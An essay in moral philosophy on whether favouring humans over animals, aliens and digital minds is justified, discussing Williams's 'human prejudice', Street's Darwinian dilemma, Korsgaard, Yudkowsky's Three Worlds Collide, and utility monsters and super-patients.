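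### Important to whom?

Williams thinks people have often been wrong to assume that humans have some definite degree of importance in the scheme of things, whether high or low. If the universe has no point of view, there is no cosmic standard by which human activities could succeed or fail. He sees the same mistake in three otherwise different views. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity thought we were very important. Martin Luther thought we were wretched, but that our wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Bertrand Russell, writing about tiny humans in a pitiless universe, seems to have thought our importance was close to zero.

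Humans are still important from our own point of view. Someone who rescues a child before a dog may only be showing that children matter more to us, and needn't believe that they matter more to the universe.

This doesn't yet answer Singer, because a racist could say that white people matter more to *him*. Williams replies that few racists have thought "he's black" was a reason in itself. They either discriminated without giving reasons or, when they had to justify themselves, made false claims about intelligence or character. But "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. If a fire traps people in a building, we send as much help as we can before we know anything else about them.

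It's hard to support this reason by pointing out that only humans have literature and advanced technology, because literature seems to have nothing to do with whether we may eat a cow. We also kill insects with sprays, though Williams finds their evolution at least as spectacular as ours. We would be pretending again that the universe takes sides if we said it is simply better for the world to contain novels than beetles. Saying only that we care more about novels would repeat the preference we were trying to justify.

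Philosophers sometimes call the view of Williams's opponents "personism", because it bases the seriousness of killing someone on the features that make a being a person, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those features should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, he can say that we value being human too.

This puts the two values on an equal footing at the start, but it doesn't show that both survive reflection. People have sincerely valued noble birth, and most of them stopped when they thought about it. The argument also has a gap when it comes to suffering. A universe without a point of view of its own still contains many points of view besides ours, and a cow's pain matters to the cow whether or not any human cares about it. We can notice that without a cosmic scale, so Singer can start from there.

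Williams thought that sympathy for animals is already a human disposition, which is why we call it "humane", and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies. He objected that they look for a justification outside human life.

### Which side are you on?

On Earth, the only question about our relations with other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue with us. Williams ends by imagining visitors from another planet because they might be able to.

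Bernard Williams thinks the ethics are easy if aliens simply want to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, because we can fight back. He also imagines visitors who are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and who want to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher might remind us that disgust isn't a moral objection, but that doesn't settle whether we could share a life with them. The best we could manage might be a promise not to attack each other.

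A third group of visitors is pleasant, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist and call on people to defend humanity. Williams thinks we already act on this appeal to species loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We rarely notice because no other species on Earth can make the same appeal for itself.

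Finally, suppose the visitors conclude that we will never give up our prejudices and that this part of the universe will not improve until someone removes us. If any rational being could share the right moral principles, the visitors might be applying them correctly. A human who believes in such principles could refuse to go along, but she couldn't be sure her refusal wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams says that "Which side are you on?" then seems to be the only question left.

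The example is less decisive than its last line makes it seem. We can object to our own extermination without mentioning our species, because killing billions of people who want to live wrongs each of them. Visitors who think a better future would justify the killing rely on a disputed theory, and an alien philosopher who believed in individual rights could oppose it too.

We can test how much loyalty matters by reversing the roles. Suppose human explorers find a quarrelsome alien species and correctly conclude that the galaxy would be more peaceful without it. If loyalty decides the matter, we should side with the explorers, but most people would presumably want someone to stop them. Williams could answer that a loyal person needn't support everything her side does, just as a patriot can oppose an unjust war. That is sensible, but it means some other value determines when loyalty has to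 give way.

In a 2009 reply to this challenge, which Grau quotes, Singer says we should reject the tribal instinct and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing us. But he would accept our removal if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

Singer may not have to believe in the cosmic viewpoint that Williams rejected. He says that ethics requires us to take up "the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. But according to a review of his exchanges with critics in The New York Review of Books, he means this as a metaphor for the human capacity to care equally about the welfare of all sentient beings. On that reading, Singer also judges from the human standpoint, and it leads him to a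 verdict that could go against humans.

Williams also objected to the idea that we should guide ourselves by an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He argued that if we felt what every creature is suffering, even for a few seconds, we would find it unendurable and would annihilate the planet if we could. Singer and Savulescu both complained that this leaves out happiness. Grau replies that anyone who felt all that pain would be too tormented for the pleasures to be much consolation.

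Grau may be right about the torment, but that doesn't count against impartiality as a standard. A doctor can divide scarce medicine fairly without feeling every patient's pain, and would probably divide it less fairly if she did.

### Is species membership arbitrary?

In his critique, subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", Savulescu considers what we would owe to beings far more capable than ourselves. He argues first that the contrast with racism is accidental. Racists could treat race as a basic reason that needs no support, and people who favour humans could offer bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and that Williams admitted this doesn't prove ours is innocent. That is a fair defence of Williams, but Savulescu's point still matters. A racist who offered no excuses and said that race just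 mattered to him would still be prejudiced, so the lack of excuses can't be what makes our attitude acceptable.

His second objection is that a species is only a group of creatures that can interbreed or that have certain chromosomes, and such facts don't matter morally. He imagines us discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, which suggests that their biology never mattered to us.

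Grau agrees that the biological category is not what matters. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, observes that enthusiasts for genetic enhancement tend to see nothing special in being human if "human" means only a member of *Homo sapiens*. Grau relies on the everyday idea of a human, which is much older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours.

The philosopher Cora Diamond gave an example of this everyday idea in 1978, when she pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse isn't rational or self-aware and can't suffer, so the features that personists care about don't easily explain why. Jeff McMahan, who like Singer is a critic of Williams, responded in a passage quoted by Grau, asking whether our funeral customs challenge his theory or his theory challenges the customs. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) argued that Singer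 and McMahan had misunderstood Williams, and she connected his essay with his wider criticisms of moral theory.

The example shows that being human means something to us beyond a list of abilities, but not that a living alien counts for less, since we can honour our dead without taking anything from anyone else. The everyday idea of being human may not even exclude aliens. If people made of silicon can count as human because we have always lived among them, it is hard to say why visitors who settled here, raised children and told jokes could never come to count. Loyalty to humanity may partly be loyalty to those whose lives we share. That loyalty might still not extend to the swarm around a distant star, because the swarm is a stranger to us, whatever it is made of.

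Savulescu's views on enhanced beings also have drawbacks. In passages that Grau quotes, he treats moral status as a matter of degree, accepts that smarter people have more of a right to live, and says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. He appeals to self-interest to defend our right to resist an attack by such beings. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

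This is a good objection to Savulescu, but not to everyone who rejects speciesism. We could say that all persons have equal standing however clever they are, so a posthuman with a mind a billion times more powerful than ours would have no more right to live than we do. Williams would ask why cleverness stops counting once someone is a person. We might answer that anyone with a life of her own to lead can lose all of it, whatever her abilities. That answer isn't a complete theory, but it doesn't depend on her species.

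### Putting our own side first

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider a more modest way to favour humans. Suppose you can rescue either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or your brother drowning on the other. Many people think you may save your brother. Your reason comes from your relationship with him, so you needn't claim that he is worth more than the strangers. Perhaps our attachment to humanity gives us reasons of the same kind.

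They also describe a similar idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A family may keep a battered dining table because of the conversations they have had around it, even though they could easily buy a better one. Similarly, we might want to preserve human life, flaws included, even if something better could replace it.

You couldn't justify saving one person instead of two by saying that he was your race or sex. Pugh and colleagues infer that an attachment has to be valuable in some way before it can justify putting someone first, so anyone who defends favouring humans has to explain why belonging to a species is more like having a brother than like sharing a skin colour. A shared history might help, since humans have built languages and institutions together over thousands of years. But people of the same race may also share a history, and we have a longer history with some animals than with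 most human strangers. Even if favouring humans is defensible, Pugh and colleagues think it can at most limit how far we should change ourselves.

Loyalty can justify helping our own kind first without implying that they are worth more. The refugees in *Accelerando* could work to save human life even if they thought the posthuman Vile Offspring had better lives than theirs. But if you save your drowning brother first, you still aren't entitled to drown the strangers near him, or to tell their families that the deaths hardly mattered. If the refugees claimed that a posthuman mind's suffering was unimportant because the mind wasn't one of their own, they would need an argument other than loyalty.

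Judging from the human standpoint doesn't force us to favour humans. Williams was right that our values come from us and that there is no outside authority to approve them. He also had a point that we can care about our own kind without apologizing. But neither claim determines how much we should care about everyone else.

### Concern for aliens as a human value

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger argue that concern for all sentient beings, which they call cosmopolitan, is itself a human value. They agree with Williams that our moral standard comes from us and not from the universe, but they think it can still include concern for other beings. A person can care about foreigners even though she learned to do so in her own country, and in the same way a human can sincerely want other species to flourish.

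One example involves a race of ant-people who would gladly kill us and lay their eggs in our bodies, and who trade with us only because we are too well defended. They feel no goodwill towards us, but Soares thinks we can still be fond of them and treat them fairly, because our concern for them never depended on theirs for us. He takes this as a sign that such concern is a value of ours that other intelligent beings won't necessarily share.

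Cosmopolitan concern doesn't mean giving every set of values equal weight. Suppose the ant-people are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a weaker species on a planet in ant-people territory. We shouldn't care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people. Soares would have us care about both species and negotiate for the Fuzzies' safety, since trade is a better way to settle such conflicts than war.

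Williams might have liked this more than his reputation suggests, since he also saw concern for animals as part of human life. The main difference is that Soares and Bensinger expect our wider sympathies to overrule our narrower ones when we reflect. They see xenophobia as a flaw we can recognize by our own deeper values. Williams was more suspicious of plans to improve humanity until it could justify itself completely, because he thought they could end in self-hatred. Neither expectation is obviously true of everyone, and some people reflect for a long time and still care mostly about their own group.

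The ant-people could make the stronger complaint that humans decide who deserves concern, how much, and what counts as fair treatment, and then consider themselves generous. Sincere concern would not answer this complaint, because an empire can care about its subjects and still be wrong to govern them without asking them.

Soares's own views show why this is a problem. If humans controlled three times as many stars as the ant-people, giving them a third of ours would leave both sides with the same number. He thinks we probably shouldn't, because although we value fairness, we would lose too much else that we value. He may be right, but this is an argument from human values for keeping human property, and the ant-people could argue just as sincerely from their own values for taking all of it.

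We can't fix this by finding a judge with no values, since such a judge would have no reason to prefer any outcome. Averaging everyone's values wouldn't be neutral either, because we would have to decide whether to count species or individuals. As we saw, Ines could cause a lot of trouble by splitting before a vote. An average would also give weight to the wish to exterminate the Fuzzies.

But our values include a distrust of people who judge their own cases. So we should be more suspicious of the verdict about the stars, which benefits us, than of the verdict about the Fuzzies, which doesn't. We should also let the ant-people argue with us and be ready to change our minds, since they may notice something we have missed. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because humans would still decide which of the ant-people's arguments were good. Whether the ant-people would be *mistaken*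 to reject our standard depends on whether values can be objectively true.

### Do other minds matter only as far as they resemble ours?

Soares extends moral concern much further than the essayist discussed in *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, who values experiences only as far as they resemble human ones. The essayist also suggests, more tentatively, that we might define consciousness as similarity to one's own mind. This would explain why many people think humans are certainly conscious, other animals less so, and plants not at all.

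It also has a consequence that the essayist is very reluctant to accept. An American who measured consciousness by similarity to her own mind would have to consider someone in sub-Saharan Africa slightly less conscious than another American. The essayist takes comfort in humans being so alike that the difference would be negligible. But even a slightly wrong answer is wrong, and this one seems wrong because how similar a person is to *me* has nothing to do with how conscious she is.

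One of the commenters objects by imagining aliens who follow the same policy. They enjoy friendship and sex as we do, but they have no humour, music, romantic love or pleasure in food. They conclude that these things, which humans value, are worthless because nothing in alien life resembles them. The commenter thinks these aliens are making the same mistake as the ones described earlier, who see no reason to prevent fires because burning doesn't distress them.

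In a reply, someone who is apparently the essayist accepts the symmetry. The reply's writer holds that humour happens to be valuable to humans, and that a world where nobody valued it would be acceptable. On this view, the aliens would disagree with the essayist's values, but nobody could show that they were objectively wrong.

This is reasonable for a world in which humour never existed. It is less convincing in a world where people laugh, because the aliens could take laughter away from them. The burning case is an even harder one for this view. If the aliens let a house full of people burn because the pain was unlike any of theirs, the essayist could dislike what they did but couldn't say they had reasoned any worse than someone who ignores alien pain.

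Whether the symmetry refutes the similarity view depends on what the view claims. The commenter mentions two soldiers on opposite sides of the First World War. If one believes a German victory would be good and the other believes it would not, they can't both be right. But if each only wants his own side to win, they don't contradict each other. Similarly, if the similarity view only describes what each side cares about, it can consistently hold that humans care most about humanlike experiences and aliens care most about alien ones.

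Resemblance to one's own experience can't determine how much an experience matters absolutely, rather than to someone in particular. If it did, a burn would matter a great deal because it resembles human pain, and hardly at all because it doesn't resemble alien pain. The essayist could avoid the contradiction by counting only resemblance to humans, but would then have to explain why humans are special and the aliens aren't. It would be more consistent to give up the claim that anything matters absolutely, as the essayist seems willing to do. But then the essayist could no longer tell the aliens that there is anything wrong with letting us burn, except that we wouldn't like it.

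The essayist also allows that some states might be better than any a human has felt, if they differ from ours only in degree, like a purer form of heroin. But a bliss a thousand times stronger than ours resembles our experience less than a mild pleasure does. If it is worth more, that is because it feels better to the one who has it, not because it is more like anything in us.

Resemblance to us is still useful evidence that a being suffers, as it was with the rat. But if the swarm suffers, its pain is no less bad for being unlike ours.

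## Would an alien with different values be mistaken?

Aliens who let a house full of people burn might be mistaken about what matters, or they might care about other things. In *Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. It would feel miserable when it remembered giving in to a brief impulse, such as hunger, against its lasting attachment to its group. But its conscience needn't agree with ours. If humans grew up in exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

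Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had used infanticide for the same purpose.

Part of our disagreement with the bees may be about circumstances. People in a lifeboat with too little water do things that would be monstrous on land. So suppose the bees have plenty of food and reliable contraception, and still think they must kill their brothers. Are they wrong?

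Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels or thinks about them, even after reflection. If these include a claim about killing one's brothers, the bees and we can't both be right, though we might be the ones who are wrong. (A realist needn't believe in the cosmic point of view that Williams rejected, any more than a mathematician does.)

Kantian constitutivists believe that moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent, so the same requirements bind anyone who acts for reasons. In a reply on the website AskPhilosophers, Greenberg (2011) says that if morality binds all possible rational beings, no rational species could evolve with moral judgements different from everyone else's. That seems too strong, because rational beings could make mistakes about morality, as they do in arithmetic. A Kantian can say that the requirements bind rational aliens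 who fail to recognise them.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. On this view, the bees are mistaken only if they have their facts wrong or their values conflict with one another. Greenberg describes a similar possibility, in which morality is a species' or a culture's own way of managing relations among its members. For instance, a culture might think it wrong ever to show pain.

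### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known evolutionary argument against realism comes from the philosopher Sharon Street. Her paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Most people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that favours should be returned. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Street claims that we inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than finished moral opinions, and that if those tendencies had been different, our considered judgements would have been different too. A male lion often kills cubs that aren't his, and their mother soon mates with him. If we had evolved more like lions, we might not condemn such killings.

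Street asks realists how these evolutionary pressures are related to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that we have also spent thousands of years reflecting on our values, which is like having a compass. Street replies that we can only test some of our values against others, so if evolution distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use to check the rest.

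The realist can say instead that evolution led us towards the truth, because it helped our ancestors to see what they had reason to do. Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons as it favoured the cheetah's speed. Street compares the judgement that you should help those who help you to the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface. Both help you survive by linking a situation to a useful response, and the judgement would be just as useful if it were false, or if there were no moral truths at all. She thinks this account is simpler and clearer than the realist's, and better explains why we have these values and not others.

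A realist could reply that evolution tracked moral truth, and Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to this idea are all flawed. But even if those objections fail, a realist who trusts human values still has to explain why evolution tracked moral truth in humans but not in Darwin's bees, since the same process shaped both.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, offers realists another reply to Street. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then evolution has given us many true beliefs about value by making us like pleasure and dislike pain, and we needed no special ability to detect value. If not, we are badly mistaken about value, and realists should admit it. Either way, Skarsaune thinks, Street has given realists nothing new to worry about. But a bee could start by supposing that killing one's brothers is usually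 good and conclude, by the same reasoning, that evolution has given bees true beliefs about value.

Another objection is that the argument would prove too much, because evolution also shaped our judgements about what we have reason to *believe*. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), critics commonly say that if Street were right, our reasons for belief would also depend on our attitudes, which they find absurd. If they are right, the argument has a flaw, but we don't yet know what it is.

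Street stresses that her evolutionary premise is partly speculative. At most, her dilemma shows that we have little reason to think we have found any independent moral truths, not that none exist. She rejects realism because she finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken. Someone who finds that easier to believe could remain a realist and be very unsure about every moral question, including whether the bees are mistaken.

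### Consistent and terrible

In a 2009 paper, Street considered "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with very strange values who make no mistakes of fact or logic. One is a Caligula whose highest aim is to make others suffer. He knows exactly what his victims feel, and none of his other values gives him a reason to stop. Street accepts that he therefore has no reason to stop. She thinks we resist this partly because we picture a human, and any actual human tyrant probably had other attachments that his cruelty went against. That is some comfort with humans, but an alien might have no such attachments.

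Parfit thought that some aims are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with everything else a person wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that agony on a Tuesday will be just as bad as on any other day. Parfit concluded that his preference is irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

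The man may seem irrational only because he keeps betraying himself. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's readings of the case, on which his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets booking an operation for that Tuesday. Chappell notes that this conflict between his earlier and later selves complicates the case. We could remove the conflict by supposing that he screams through the operation but never wishes he had chosen Wednesday. He would still seem to be missing something, but it would be less obvious that he had made an error.

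The example is convincing mostly because the line at Tuesday is so arbitrary. Caligula's aim and the bees' aim aren't arbitrary in this way. To call them irrational, Parfit has to claim directly that another creature's agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it. Many of us find this obvious, but the bees find their duty obvious too, and Parfit has no further argument that would persuade someone who isn't already convinced.

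### Obligations from agency alone

Christine Korsgaard hoped to find an argument that would move anyone. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that we can step back from our impulses and ask whether to act on them. To answer, we need reasons, and we get them from the ways we value ourselves, for example as a parent or a citizen. You can give up any one of these identities, but you can't give up all of them and still have reasons to act. So whenever you act for a reason, you are valuing yourself as a being who needs reasons. Korsgaard calls this your humanity, though an alien could have it. She then argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public and can't belong to one person alone, so if your humanity gives you reasons, anyone else's must give you reasons too.

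If the argument works, a bee that asks herself whether to kill her brother is already committed to valuing him, as long as he can ask such questions too. We wouldn't need to find any moral facts out in the world. Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, says that David Velleman pursues the same Kantian strategy, which tries to explain how morality can be objective without a "normative reality" for moral judgements to describe.

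The hardest step to accept in Korsgaard's argument is the one from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours. Perhaps I must treat my own reasons as important in order to act, but it doesn't follow that I must give any weight to yours. A bee might not even treat her own reasons as important, because she might value herself only as part of the hive. Korsgaard could reply that when someone shouts "Stop, you're hurting me", we hear a reason and not just a noise. Most humans do, but she needed to prove that every possible agent would.

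Requiring consistency isn't enough to show that an alien with different values is mistaken either. A bee could sincerely hold that her sisters should have killed *her* if she had been born male.

David Enoch raised a different problem in 2006. Suppose Korsgaard has shown that nobody counts as an agent without valuing other agents. The bee might answer that she is then a "shmagent", who plans and acts much as agents do but doesn't value other agents. She might then ask why she should want to be an agent. Defenders reply that she can't ask for a reason without already taking part in agency. But that brings back the question of how much anyone who wants reasons is committed to.

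### Pebbles and the word "should"

In a 2008 fable, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a species whose passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. Heaps of 7 or 13 are correct, but heaps of 8 or 9 are not. The pebble-sorters can't say why, and they have fought wars over which large heaps are correct. A human reader can see that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. So a pebble-sorter who admires a heap of 91 is mistaken by her own standard, because 91 is 7 times 13.

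However, she isn't mistaken about what is *right* if Yudkowsky's account of moral words is correct. He proposes that when humans say "should", they refer to the standard they are trying to apply when they think about happiness, fairness, freedom and so on. The pebble-sorters' word refers to primeness, so when they say that someone should scatter a heap of 8, they aren't talking about morality or making a false claim about it. This account also explains why changing our minds with a pill wouldn't make torture right. The word "right" would still refer to the standard we have now, which torture fails.

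This avoids saying that anything goes, while admitting that our standard isn't built into the universe. But it can make a serious conflict look like a difference in vocabulary. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) imagines two communities with different words for what one ought to do. The first community's word applies to killing one person to save five, and the second's applies to letting the five die. Both communities may know everything about both standards, so neither has a false belief. They still disagree in action, because one would kill the person and the other wouldn't. Clarke-Doane says they face the same problem of what to do as they would if they disagreed about what they ought to do.

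Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on humans having one standard between them. His own best-known story gives us some reason to doubt that.

### Three Worlds Collide

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate his views on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. A human starship meets two alien species beside an exploded star. The first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, introduces one of them, a crystalline species the crew call the Babyeaters. Each parent may have a hundred children and eats nearly all of them. The children can already talk when they are eaten, and they scream as their parents swallow them. The ship's engineer later works out that a child's brain survives in the stomach for about a month, probably in great pain.

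The Babyeaters eat their young, but they also love them, value honour and friendship, and have had no wars since they adopted the scientific method. Long ago their ancestors penned up their young together and couldn't feed them all. Tribes that ate some of the young did better, and they punished parents who hid a child. The Babyeaters' later virtues grew out of the emotions that enforced this rule. Their word for "good" means "to eat children", and they use one symbol for both "wrong" and "mercy". Modern technology would let them have just one child at a time, but they think that would destroy what matters most in life.

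Yudkowsky has admitted that he needed baby-eating aliens for his story and made up the evolutionary explanation afterwards, so the story doesn't show how likely such a species is.

The crew can't bear to leave the children to die, but they don't want to exterminate the adults either. Meanwhile, the Babyeaters are so troubled by a species that spares its young that they send the humans a long, carefully composed argument for eating babies. They try to appeal to universal principles, pointing out for instance that killing most of one's offspring speeds up evolution. None of the humans is convinced, and one notices that the Babyeaters were eating babies long before they had heard of evolution. But Peter Watts, who wrote *Blindsight*, remarks in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew also have a harder time than we might expect explaining what is wrong with eating babies.

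Then a third ship arrives, belonging to a much more powerful species. In *The Super Happy People*, these newcomers explain that they feel whatever others feel and never thought to exclude pain. They have got rid of suffering among themselves. They find the misery of the Babyeaters' children intolerable, along with the ordinary unhappiness of human children, which human parents could prevent but don't. To the humans, a life without any pain or grief seems to lack much that they care about.

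The Super Happy People propose a compromise. The Babyeaters would keep eating their young, but only before they become conscious. Humans would give up suffering. In return, humans and the Super Happy People would adopt some of the Babyeaters' values and start eating unconscious offspring of their own. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Super Happy People destroy the Babyeaters' ship and set out to change the species anyway.

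Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity gives in and people on Earth wait for the change. In the "True Ending", the crew blow up the star of a human colony to cut the route between the Super Happy People and the rest of humanity. The colony has fifteen billion people, and most can't be evacuated in time. The Super Happy People can still reach the Babyeaters in either ending, so the Babyeater children will be safe.

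The fan wiki page *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, on All The Tropes, reports that one of the most common reactions to the story is that the Normal Ending is better. If "should" refers to a single human standard, then either Yudkowsky or many of these readers are wrong about what it requires. He could say that they would agree after enough reflection, but the story gives us no reason to expect this. If "should" instead refers to slightly different things for different people, then some disagreements between humans would be like our disagreement with the pebble-sorters.

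### Condemning and persuading

An anti-realist can judge by her own values that the Babyeaters' practice of eating conscious children is horrible, and can go to war over it, without contradicting herself. But she can't expect the Babyeaters to agree with her once they know all the facts and think clearly. If their values are coherent, nothing in those values gives her a basis for persuading them.

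Realists are not obviously better at persuasion, since it can be impossible to convince someone of a truth. But a realist who condemns the Babyeaters says that they are *mistaken*, and so has to explain how humans came to know better. The Babyeaters can explain our views in the same way we explain theirs, by saying that an accident of biology let humans raise most of their young and that we came to see this as a virtue.

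The best realist answer is probably about pain. All three species know that it is terrible for a child when its parent eats it. Even the Babyeaters think the sacrifice is noble partly because they give up something they love. So perhaps everyone sees that suffering is bad, and the Babyeaters have let a tribal rule override it. This is more promising than claiming that humans have a special gift for ethics. Street would answer that almost any species that evolved would come to dislike injury and care for some of its young, whether or not there were moral truths. Agreement that pain is bad also doesn't settle how much pain a species may accept for the sake of something else. The Super Happy People could accuse us of the mistake we see in the Babyeaters on that question.

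The two views also give the crew different reasons to listen to the Babyeaters' argument. If there is a moral truth that any species might have missed, the argument could be evidence that humans are wrong, and the crew might be about to kill billions of people to defend a mistake. If there is no such truth, the crew still have to ask whether their own values, on reflection, support what they are about to do. They might still read the argument to understand the aliens, or out of respect for the work behind it, but they needn't worry that the Babyeaters have found a moral truth that humans missed.

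### Bad values and moral standing

Whether a Babyeater's values are mistaken doesn't determine whether anyone can wrong it. We can wrong a murderer by torturing him, even if his values are appalling and he will never give them up. Likewise, an adult Babyeater who can suffer and has friends and plans has moral standing on nearly every account we have looked at. The crew are right to hesitate before destroying the species and to worry about changing it by force. When one officer suggests altering the Babyeaters so that they have only one child each, another answers that they would grow up loathing themselves.

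The adults' standing doesn't give them a right to carry on, because their children have standing too. Good values don't give a being standing. A device that printed flawless moral advice might have no more standing than a book. The Super Happy People matter because they feel and care about things, not because they are kind.

Whether the Vile Offspring are mistaken about what Earth is worth or just care about other things, their values don't settle their moral standing. The Babyeaters' children are the clearest case. Any child the crew rescued would probably grow up wanting to eat its own children, but that is no reason to leave it in its parent's stomach.

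## How much would alien minds and their worlds matter beside ours?

A Babyeater child and a human child both have moral standing, but that doesn't settle which of them a rescue crew should save if their ship has room for only one. Many people would save the human out of loyalty, but as we saw, loyalty doesn't show that the human's life is worth more. Some imaginable aliens might even be worth far more than we are.

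An alien's interests could matter more than a human's in two ways. Suppose an alien and a human both have headaches and we have one pill. If the alien's headache is ten times as painful, we have a reason to give it the pill because it has more welfare to gain. If the headaches are equally painful, our only reason to favour the alien would be that it has higher moral standing, so that the same pain matters more when the alien feels it. In Shulman and Bostrom's terms, the first alien could be a super-beneficiary and the second a super-patient.

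### Utility monsters

Utilitarians think we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this would require us to give everything, even our lives, to a "utility monster", a being that always gains much more from a sacrifice than its victims lose.

Derek Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But he pointed out that millions of extra people would raise the same problem, and we can easily imagine them. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans out of the same resources. The least exotic is that they could need fewer resources to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Other ways depend on what welfare is. If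 friendship and virtue are good for us in themselves, a digital mind might keep up more and deeper friendships for far longer than we can, and never do anything wrong.

The size of a mind could also affect how efficiently it produces welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, huge numbers of tiny minds would be most efficient, while if it grows faster, a few giant minds would be. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size were the most efficient. They add that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that humans produce welfare as efficiently as possible, though it doesn't show how far we fall short.

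The best objection to feeding people to the utility monster is that nobody experiences the total welfare. You accept pain at the dentist because you will benefit later, but when the monster eats you, the monster benefits, and its enjoyment doesn't compensate you. So it could gain much more than you lose and still have no right to take your life.

This protects what we already have, but it helps less when we need something from a common pool. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because machines have taken their jobs, and digital citizens qualify for it too. They can copy themselves so quickly that an equal share of the money soon becomes too small to feed a human. If the government instead tries to give everyone an equal *benefit*, it will spend nearly all the money on digital citizens, because the sum that feeds a human for a day supports a digital citizen for a year. Either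 way, humans starve even though nobody has taken anything from them, unless the government favours them or limits copying.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two threats: a single being that gets more out of resources than any human can, and a crowd of beings that outweighs us only by being numerous. We can reject the claims of a single being like Nozick's utility monster on the grounds that a human's need to stay alive is more urgent than the monster's billionth unit of bliss. Those grounds don't apply to a billion digital people who each need to stay alive as much as we do, so their claims are harder to resist, even though they are much less monstrous than Nozick's creature.

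### Could anyone outrank a person?

Kagan thinks that moral standing comes in degrees, and that we should multiply the weight of a being's interests by its degree of standing. The degree depends on psychological capacities, and a being could have more of these capacities than we do.

In 2009 the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued instead that moral status depends on crossing a threshold. On his view, roughly, anyone who can respond to reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable in turn is a person, and all persons have the same standing. Someone who could do these things far better than we can wouldn't have higher standing.

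Thomas Douglas argued in 2013 that Buchanan's case fails, and Jeff McMahan has also taken seriously the possibility that some beings could have higher moral standing than persons. Most people think a human has higher standing than a mouse because of what human minds can do, so it would be convenient for us if greater abilities stopped making a difference at exactly our level. We may not be able to say which ability would give a being higher standing than persons, but that doesn't show there is none. Nicholas Agar has pointed out that a sheep couldn't say what gives persons higher standing than sheep.

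Abilities could raise moral standing without making clever humans outrank other humans, contrary to the usual objection. Standing might go up in steps, with all humans on one step and some aliens on the next.

Equal headaches are a bigger problem for the view that an alien could have higher moral standing than a human. If a human's headache and an alien's feel equally bad and disrupt equally important plans, it is hard to see why the alien's would matter more because the alien can prove harder theorems. But anyone who says this should probably also accept that a mouse's pain matters as much as an equally bad human pain. Singer is happy to accept that, but many people who dislike the idea of super-patients are not.

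Higher moral standing might make more difference to the ethics of killing. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save two others, but are less troubled by killing one mouse to save two. If super-patients ranked as far above us as we rank above mice, it might be permissible to kill one human to save two of them. Douglas takes seriously the worry that harming ordinary humans would become permissible in more cases. Buchanan's threshold offers some protection, because a human, unlike a mouse, can refuse to be used, give reasons for refusing, and hold the killer to account. A superintelligence may do all this more eloquently, but it isn't clear that this would give it a stronger right to refuse.

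### The two-envelopes problem

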